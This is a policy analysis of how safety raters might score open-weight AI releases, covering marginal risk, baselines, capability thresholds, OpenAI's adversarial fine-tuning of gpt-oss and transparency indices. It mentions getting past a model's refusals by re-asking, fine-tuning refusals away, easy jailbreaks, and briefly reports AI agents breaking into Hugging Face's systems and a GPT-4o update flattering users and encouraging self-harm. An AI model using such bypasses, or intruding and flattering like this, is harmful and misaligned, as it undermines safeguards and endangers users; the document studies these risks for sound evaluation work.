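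A new model can add risk without being more capable if it is easier to run. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. In early 2025, the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000, while people could run small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model on a personal computer. If a new release puts the same dangerous ability on a laptop, far more people can use it, and a rater who compares only test scores would miss the added risk.

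### How far open models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI estimates that open models were four months behind closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test was generous to open models, which only had to beat the older leader in 5% of Epoch's resampled results. If they had to score higher outright, the estimated lag would rise to six months.

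For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer cyber estimate from October.

| Source | What it measured | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Varied by date | 4 months on average |
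| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October, because the two organisations used different tests. The estimate of the general lag may also be too low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But it adds that private testers may run open models through outside services that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

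From the lag between an open-weight model and the leading hosted models, a rater can estimate roughly how long defenders with access to the hosted models have had to prepare. The lag doesn't measure the danger added by releasing the weights, because a model four months behind the leading hosted models may still be the most capable one that anybody can run without filters or monitoring.

The same lag in months can also reflect very different gaps in capability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, in two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps. If an open model did match them after the usual delay, the danger would grow sharply even though the lag hadn't changed.

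Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI puts the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, at their developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. An attacker may do more damage with the cheaper of two equally skilled models, because the same budget pays for more attempts, in this case over forty times as many.

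A model that trails the leaders can still be harmful. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. The marginal risk depends on whether attackers could have done this as cheaply with another model or by hand.

Defenders can use the same downloaded models, which may offset some of the harm. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. When Kapoor and colleagues estimated a low marginal risk for cyberattacks, they assumed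 that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools and invest in using them. That assumption seems safer for a large technology company than for a hospital.

### Three possible baselines

A rater could compare a new release with the open models already available to download, with all existing models and tools, or with what was possible on some fixed date. Kimi K3 shows how much the choice matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

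K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, reached step 11. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3 therefore added a substantial ability compared with existing open models, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

The leading US hosted models reached step 28.5 on average, and four publicly released closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests. K3 therefore seems to add no risk if the baseline includes all existing models. But a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a more skilled hosted model. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

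Hosted models belong in the baseline, but only to the extent that attackers can get harmful help from them. In an invented example, malicious users could do 100 units of harm with an unguarded hosted model, 60 with a new open model, and 40 with the best existing download. If the hosted safeguards stop 90% of the harm, attackers can do only 10 units with the hosted model, so the old download is their best option. The new release then adds

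60 − 40 = 20.

If jailbreaks are so easy that the safeguards stop only 30% of the harm, attackers can already do 70 units of harm with the hosted model, and the new release adds nothing. This assumes that attackers use whichever model helps them most. Measured this way, an open-weight developer would lose fewer points because a rival ran a badly guarded service.

A fixed past date avoids that problem, because nothing rivals do later can change the baseline. Anthropic used 2023 as its baseline for judging a model's risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The Forum objects to fixed standards because the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and because a careful developer could fall behind less careful rivals. A 2023 baseline would also amount to something close to a flat penalty in a rating, since by 2026 almost any competitive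 model can do things that no model could do in 2023, and the rater would deduct points for nearly every release.

### Small additions that accumulate

A baseline that moves with each release has the opposite fault. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a catastrophic misuse of AI is 1.0% a year, and a rater deducts points only when a release adds more than 0.25 percentage points to that chance. Five developers then release models one after another, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

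| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added by this release (points) | Added since the start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Every release passes, no developer loses a point, and the risk doubles. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

If the rater measured from the start instead, the second release would fail because it takes the total increase to 0.4. The second developer added no more risk than the first, but the first release would have already used up most of the allowance.

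A single developer can also exploit a moving baseline. A model that adds 0.4 points would fail, but the developer could first publish a weaker version that adds 0.2 and wait for it to become part of the baseline. The full model would then add only 0.2 and pass too. A rater can prevent this by excluding a developer's own recent releases from the baseline.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) defend using marginal risk to assess open models. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised tests for models at the same level, and lighter measures for models well below it. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that small increases in risk can compound even when every release looks acceptable. They therefore want developers to review the release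 threshold periodically, but they don't say how much accumulated risk should change it.

Comparing a model with the leading closed models can also obscure how much it improves on earlier open ones. K3 did significantly worse than the leading hosted models on cyber tests, so on those skills alone it might qualify for lighter measures, even though it did better than any earlier open model. Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.ai publishes the weights of its flagship models, so it has an obvious interest in a rule that would reduce the requirements for most open-weight developers.

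Kapoor and colleagues list other limits of their method. It can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, which matters a great deal for an irreversible decision. It also can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so even with a reliable estimate of marginal risk, a rater couldn't tell whether the developer had made the right decision.

### When rivals would release anyway

Suppose three developers have finished equally capable models, and publishing any one of them would raise the yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.6%. Once one is public, publishing the other two adds no further risk. Each developer can say that its rivals are about to publish, so its own release will make no difference. If all three publish, the risk rises by 0.6 percentage points, but each release has a marginal risk of zero when the baseline assumes that the other two models are public.

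Cooperative game theory has a standard way to divide a joint effect like this, called the Shapley value. It takes every possible order of release and averages what each developer adds. Each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, when it adds 0.6, and adds nothing in the rest. So each is responsible for

0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 points.

These shares add up to the whole increase, so the ratings account for all of the added risk. But a rater would have to know which developers had comparable models ready, and developers rarely publish that.

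The excuse is also weaker when the rival's model is months away. If a rival would have published an equally dangerous model six months later, releasing now still exposes the public to six extra months of risk, or 0.6 × 6/12 = 0.3 percentage points. A rater should either leave unreleased models out of the baseline or discount them for the chance that their developers delay or cancel the release. Otherwise, developers could excuse their own releases by predicting that rivals will release similar models.

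### What this does to a rating

A score built on marginal risk depends on other companies' releases as well as the developer's own. In early July 2026, Z.ai would have lost points because GLM-5.2 was the leading open model for cyberattacks. Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Once people could download K3, a rater comparing GLM-5.2 with the best open alternative would have found that GLM-5.2 added little risk, and Z.ai's score would have risen without Z.ai doing anything.

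A practices score avoids this if the rater uses the baseline from the day of release, when K3's weights weren't available. A risk score has to reflect the current danger, and if two open models are equally dangerous, each appears to add no risk while the other is available. The rater could divide the risk between them, as in the example with three developers, or report the total risk from open models separately from company scores.

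Fixing the baseline date still favours developers that release later. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability loses points, while one that publishes an equal model a month later loses almost none. This may be useful, since it discourages developers from going first and gives defenders more time. But it also rewards a developer that waits for a reckless rival to publish, then releases its own model straight afterwards without testing it. It might be fair to disregard the second release when scoring risk, but that developer should still lose points for skipping the tests if the score measures safety practices.

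Measuring marginal risk requires tests that compare models under the same conditions. Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. Raters could ask developers to publish such comparisons, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and give credit to those that name their baseline and explain why they chose it.

### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

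Some developers apply the same reasoning to their own promises. The Frontier Model Forum describes clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors don't match them. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its requirements if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

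Google says it may base its decision to adopt some measures on whether other companies do, because the measures do much less good if only one company uses them. It may also lower the security around a model that is no more capable than widely available ones, if those haven't demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Under a framework it has since rewritten, Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. It promised to remain more cautious than that competitor and to argue for regulation. Meta, which has also rewritten its framework, counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, including other companies' models.

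A reasonable argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on a hosted model may annoy customers without protecting anyone if criminals can already download an unguarded model with the same dangerous ability. But a company that promises to stay stricter than a careless competitor can still weaken its safeguards a lot. On an invented ten-point scale of protection, it could drop from 8 to 3 and still be more cautious than a rival at 2.

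An open-weight release could add risk indirectly by giving developers of hosted models a reason to weaken their own protections. An estimate of marginal risk that treats other companies' behaviour as fixed would miss this effect. The effect could last, because those developers can cite the downloadable model as a justification for as long as copies exist.

Raters of safety frameworks should count these clauses against hosted and open-weight developers alike. They should deduct less if a clause requires the company to show that relaxing its safeguards adds little risk and to announce the change. The clause should also name some protections that the company will keep whatever its competitors do.

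## Penalizing release only above a capability level

A rater can prevent competitors' releases from affecting a developer's score by considering only what the released model can do. Under a conditional rule, publishing weights doesn't lower the score if the model is below a stated level of dangerous ability, but lowers it a lot if the model is at or above that level. On a 100-point scale, a rater might deduct nothing for a model that gives a novice little help with a biological weapon, and 25 points for one that gives substantial help.

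The rule needs a separate level for each kind of danger, and reaching any one of them should trigger the deduction. Suppose the level is 60 out of 100 in both biology and cybersecurity, and a model scores 20 in biology and 90 in cybersecurity. Its average is 55, so a rule based on the average would not penalize its release, even though the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

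### Absolute and relative thresholds

A capability threshold can be absolute, based on what a model can do, or relative, based on how the model ranks, for example whether it is its developer's flagship. The word "frontier" is ambiguous because it can mean a model near the limit of what any AI can do or just the best model a company has.

The AI Safety Index uses "frontier" relative to a developer's other models. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b "non-frontier" and DeepSeek's R1 "frontier". Anyone could download either model, and neither had tamper-resistant safeguards. But OpenAI also had a stronger hosted model, GPT-5, so the institute began OpenAI's entry by stating that the company protects its frontier weights.

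The two open models scored similarly on biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI to run four tests on a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than the May 2025 version of R1 with a web browser. Nobody had trained R1 in the same way, which might have closed the gap. The comparison covers only biology, and OpenAI published it. Still, it gives no reason to treat the release of R1 as the more dangerous of the two.

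A relative threshold can therefore miss a dangerous release by a leading developer and penalize a harmless one by a developer that has nothing better, which makes it a poor measure of risk. It still provides a little evidence about a developer's practices, since a company that keeps its best model hosted has shown that it can withhold weights.

Even an absolute threshold usually depends on a comparison. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model. If their other tools improve, the same model gives them less extra help and could drop below the threshold. To keep the threshold fixed, a rater has to fix the baseline, for example by measuring against a novice with a search engine and no AI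 model.

Comparing models to a fixed past baseline doesn't have to give every release nearly the same penalty, as a 2023 baseline would, as long as the capability threshold is set at serious danger. Writing better code for a shopping site, for example, wouldn't count toward the threshold.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A capability threshold needs a test that the model's refusals can't distort. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained it for dangerous tasks and measured how well it performed them.

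Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They simulated this attacker with OpenAI's own training tools. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and could leave its general ability intact. For biology, they also trained it on expert material and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the High level in that area and that a little more training wouldn't get it there.

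The biology tests compared the altered model with human experts, three open models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking), and a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High capability level, so o3 served as a reference point for performance below that level.

| Biology test | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
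|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Know-how that experts rarely write down | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Below | Below | Slightly above R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. After the hostile training, the model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

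In cybersecurity, by contrast, hostile training raised the model's score on the hardest puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. A test of the unmodified model might therefore come fairly close to the worst case in cybersecurity, though it could be badly misleading in biology. This evidence comes from only one model in 2025, and a model that refuses cyber tasks would need hostile training before testing, as in biology.

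OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also addresses marginal risk, and finds that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That finding depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study and were closer to gpt-oss than R1 had been.

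### How far to trust the result

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers saw a draft and some unpublished details, and had one hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as very urgent. For example, it added a test built from unpublished lab procedures, because a model might have seen published ones in training. It declined an urgent recommendation to use better supporting software for the model in all the tests, because it expected little gain.

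The outside check was real, but it covered only the method. OpenAI's own staff did the hostile training, and its own advisers decided whether the model had crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set. In SecureBio's tests, the most independent part of the evidence, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. That is less reassuring than the table suggests, though SecureBio also found the model less reliable than o3.

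Wallace and colleagues say they might have underestimated the danger because their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also gave the rival open models no hostile training, so those models were probably more dangerous than their scores indicate, and gpt-oss probably added less to the existing risk than the comparison implies.

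The study is also relevant to how much credit a rater should give for filtering. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Halving the material seems to have had little effect, unlike the near-complete removal in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments.

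### What other open-weight developers have published

Casper and colleagues checked ten open-weight model families from 2025, and only gpt-oss came with results from this kind of attack. By early June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no details published by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral of tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. Z.ai had published GLM-5's score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but as evidence of the model's quality rather than as part of a risk assessment.

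No open-weight developer is known to have published an equivalent of OpenAI's study for a 2026 model. Meta has promised a full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open, which could be the first if it includes tests of hostile fine-tuning.

A conditional rule needs a default for models that nobody has tested properly. If the rater assumes that untested models are below the capability threshold, developers can avoid the deduction by not testing, but if the rater assumes they are above it, a student project with a tiny model loses 25 points. The rater could instead base the default on general capability, presuming that a model is safe if it is much weaker than models others have tested and cleared, and asking the developer for evidence if it is as capable as models that others restrict. A developer that supplies no evidence would take the deduction, but could get it reversed by publishing the tests.

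### Proposals and rules that tie release to capability

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which a developer may release a model more openly if it demonstrates more safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads to researchers with verified credentials, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Other people could experiment with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

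The middle tier is the useful idea for a rating. A developer that gives the weights to 50 approved laboratories has taken less risk than one that posts them on Hugging Face, and should lose fewer points. The limited release still carries some risk, because one careless laboratory could leak the files permanently. Özcan and colleagues leave it to government AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity to set the thresholds.

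Tse and colleagues separate "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which give early warning that a developer should tighten its precautions. They argue that the triggers should be more conservative for open-weight models, because the safeguards around a hosted model can reduce some of the danger. They also want developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the misuse. This makes sense for a decision about release, but a rater would have to judge all three factors as well as the model's capability. By helping to write the framework, Z.ai has at least admitted that the same ability can call for more caution in an open model than in a hosted one.

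The EU AI Act already has a similar rule. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public.

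The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the line. Computing power is easy to count, but it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, according to OpenAI. Even if every processor had run at its full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which no real training run manages, the total would be

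2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold for the EU's presumption, although OpenAI found it plausible enough that the model could become dangerous that it ran a study to check. A rater could use that threshold to decide which models to examine, but shouldn't use it to decide which ones lose points.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Özcan and colleagues write that, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses that use the model. They worry that hosted models will face strict scrutiny while equally capable open ones get little.

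Meta's safety framework is the clearest example of a company tying its releases to capability. The 2025 version had three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards one until it had reduced the risk to "moderate", the level at which it could release models. The current version allows Meta to deploy models at the "High" level with mitigations.

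That change matters a great deal for open weights, because Meta's filters and account bans don't apply once someone downloads the model. Meta's rule is much stricter if it counts only measures that still work after release. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model, it rated the cyber risk as moderate because it judged that the model didn't materially change the threat. Meta now says that the open version met its thresholds for release. A rater should give credit for the threshold only if Meta assessed the open version with its refusals removed.

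### Whether open models have reached the levels that laboratories restrict

Penalizing release only above a capability level would change few scores if no open model came near that level. Several developers already treat hosted models as exceeding thresholds the developers set themselves. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025 and, by 2026, GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning level in cybersecurity but not the level at which Google's framework calls for stronger measures.

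General benchmarks suggest that open models have caught up with some restricted ones. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly able to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, beat Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mentions a later model, V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek says scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks.

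But OpenAI's study included that same version of R1, and R1's biology scores were generally below those of o3, which OpenAI placed under the High level. A model can therefore match a restricted one on general tests and still be weaker in the area that led to the restriction. R1 might also have reached the threshold after hostile training, or Anthropic's threshold may be lower than OpenAI's. Anthropic's tests and thresholds for Opus 4 weren't public, so nobody outside the company could check.

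In cybersecurity, the evidence is newer and suggests that open-weight models are closer to the capability threshold. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, no model it tested could finish a simulated network attack unaided. A year later, Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks once, though the simulations differ, so the comparison is rough. Epoch AI's October estimate of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones in cybersecurity would put GLM-5.3 about level with the leading hosted models of the preceding spring, roughly when GPT-5.5 came out.

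The best open models may therefore be at or near OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, but nobody has published a test that settles it. Even less is known about biology, because the developers of the strongest open models haven't published the results needed to tell. A rater applying the conditional rule today would have to rely heavily on the default for untested models.

### Vague lines and moving lines

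Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave room for honest disagreement. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that creating a biological weapon still took considerable expertise and that AI couldn't yet fully automate it, but RAND was far more worried about the near future. The National Academies looked mostly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked at chatbots, so even the choice of what to test can shift a threshold.

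A rater can make the rule less vague by naming the tests and the scores in advance. This makes the rule predictable, but it treats a test score as if it were the danger itself. It also stops developers from moving the threshold, as Meta did for High models. If a rater checked each developer only against that developer's own threshold, a developer could improve its safety score by raising the threshold.

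### Tests that miss a dangerous ability

Every test has some error. Suppose the line is 60, a model's true level is 63, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 3 points. The model has about a 16% chance of scoring below 60 and avoiding the deduction. If the rater lowers the trigger to 54, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But the chance of a deduction for a model with a true level of 57, which is below the real line, rises from 16% to 84%.

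A rater might well accept that trade for a release that nobody can undo, as Tse and colleagues essentially recommend. The lower trigger only protects against random error, though. If the testers miss 10 points of the model's ability, the model at 63 will score about 53 on average and pass more often than not, even with the lower trigger. Hostile fine-tuning, good tools and outside testers can address this underestimation, and a rater could set a lower trigger for developers that have used none of them.

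A capability threshold also misses harm that doesn't depend on the released model's own capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A model that is harmless by itself could therefore help someone jailbreak a more dangerous closed one.

### Aiming just below the line

A rule that raises the penalty from 0 to 25 points when a model's capability score reaches 60 gives developers a strong reason to stay at 59. Whether that is bad depends on how they do it. If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data until the model scores below 60, the rule has worked, and the public gets a safer model. Raters should encourage efforts like Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

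Developers can lower a model's capability score without making it less capable by using weak testing tools, skipping the hostile fine-tuning, or running the test repeatedly and publishing only the lowest score. In the example above, the model with a true level of 63 had a 16% chance of passing a single test. If its developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 58%. A rater can counter this by asking developers to report every run, or by having someone else run the final test.

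Raising the deduction in steps would also help. If a developer lost 10 points at a yellow line and another 15 at a red one, it would gain less from staying just below either line. The rater would still treat models at 59 and 61 differently, but by a smaller amount.

### Abilities that grow after release

A model can test below the capability level accurately at release and become more dangerous later. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, and better tools will keep appearing for years after the weights are out. More computing power also increases what a model can do. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest hacking puzzles. They thought that this many attempts would deter an attacker who needed to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-funded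 group could afford them when searching public code for weaknesses. As running the model gets cheaper, more groups will be able to afford them.

The developer can allow for some of this before release by testing with the best tools available and leaving a margin for improvement, though the size of the margin is mostly guesswork. If a model scores 50 at launch and better tools add 4 points a year, it will reach a threshold of 60 after two and a half years. A risk score should then include the deduction, even though the weights haven't changed. A practices score should fall only if the developer ignored foreseeable improvements, such as users giving the model a web browser.

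## Credit for transparency and outside research

Developers that publish weights often want credit for openness, but the word can mean at least three things. It can mean access to the weights, or public information about how the developer made the model, including the training data and computing power it used. It can also mean telling the public how the developer manages the model's risks, for example by publishing test results and the conditions under which it would hold a model back.

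A developer can release a model's weights and disclose very little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 at 75% for disclosing basic information about the model, but 0% for its risks and 0% for measures against them. OpenAI's o3, a hosted model, scored 0% for basic information, 60% for risks and 80% for measures against them.

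### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published this index since 2023. The latest edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Two researchers scored each company separately, then settled their disagreements. The companies could respond before publication. Seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, using an AI agent to find material they had missed.

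One indicator is whether the developer has published the weights of its flagship model, so releasing them directly earns one point out of 100. The table shows each company's total score and its scores in three of the areas the index covers.

| Company | Model | Weights | Model information | Risks | Measures against risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% | 95 |
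| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Hosted | 75% | 40% | 40% | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 75% | 60% | 60% | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Hosted | 25% | 60% | 80% | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Hosted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Hosted | 0% | 40% | 60% | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Hosted | 0% | 60% | 80% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 31 |
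| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Hosted | 0% | 0% | 20% | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Hosted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Hosted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |

(The paper contains two different totals for Anthropic and one for Meta that doesn't fit its averages. The totals here for Anthropic, Meta and Mistral are the ones that fit best, and the last two could be off by a point or two.)

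The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight others about 35. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. The correlation depends on a few companies, since the median open-weight developer scores 32, compared with 37 for the others.

A developer's business model seems to matter more than whether it releases weights. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent, perhaps because those customers ask harder questions about what they are buying. Four of the thirteen companies fit that description: IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon. Without them, the open-weight developers average 30 and the others 28, and one point of that difference is credit for publishing weights. The sample is too small to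 prove that release has no effect on transparency, but a grader shouldn't assume that developers that publish weights also disclose more.

The same is true of safety tests. Only four companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs publish their flagship models' weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't.

The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that this comparison needs care because the criteria changed. The researchers made many indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged.

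The index also avoids some of the indirect penalties found in safety ratings. An open-weight developer usually can't know how people use downloaded copies, but Wan and colleagues generally still give a company the point if it says it lacks the information and names whoever has it. Another indicator asks what the developer does to prevent theft of its weights. IBM and AI21 Labs both earned that point, although anyone can download the models they were scored on. This approach works because the index measures disclosure. A safety rating could use the same rule about missing information in a disclosure score. The rule would make little sense in a risk score, because admitting that nobody monitors a model doesn't make the model safer.

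Eight companies appear in both this index and the Future of Life Institute's safety index for Summer 2026. The two rank them in a fairly similar order, partly because the safety index also rewards disclosure. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. It earned much of its transparency score by describing how it built R1, including the hardware and the length of the training run, but it disclosed little about risks. The comparison is loose because the safety index graded a later DeepSeek model.

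### The Openness Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes a rating that gives far more weight to release. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* lists six components, each scored from 0 to 3:

- access to the model's weights
- the licence for the weights
- access to the training data
- the licence for the data
- disclosure of the training method
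- the licence for the training code

The two data scores are averages over the model's main training and the later training that refines it. The six scores add up to a maximum of 18, and Artificial Analysis converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

A hosted model with a normal API and no other disclosure gets 2 points for access and nothing else, which converts to 11. If its developer publishes the weights under a licence with no meaningful restrictions, the model gets 3 for access and 3 for the licence, and its score becomes

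100 × (3 + 3) ÷ 18 = 33.

Release alone therefore triples the score. Publishing a thorough study of the model's ability to help with biological weapons would add nothing, because no component covers risks. That omission is reasonable in a rating designed to show customers and researchers what they can use, but it makes the score a poor substitute for a safety rating.

Z.ai shows how far openness and safety scores can diverge. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* gives Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as an example of a model with the best possible licence, so GLM-4.6 earns at least 33 on that index before its data or methods are considered. Yet Z.ai got only 0.88 out of 4 in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

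The highest scores go to developers that release much more than model weights. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, comes first. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the institute released its data, its software and full details of how it trained the model to reason. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scores 67, or 12 of the 18 points. Five of its 12 points are for the weights and their licence, and the other seven are for what Nvidia published about its data and methods. The European Open Source AI Index, another rating of openness, describes weights as "the most inscrutable component" of a model and notes that Meta released little else with Llama.

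### Which safety research needs weights

Many safety studies can use a hosted model. Casper and colleagues note that outside evaluators discovered that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm. They could do this from the model's answers, without its weights.

Research on a model's internal workings requires access to more than its answers. To find out whether a model represents information that its answers leave out, researchers record the numbers its layers produce as it runs, look for patterns, and then alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Some APIs return the model's scores for each possible next word, but those scores show only the last step. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals.

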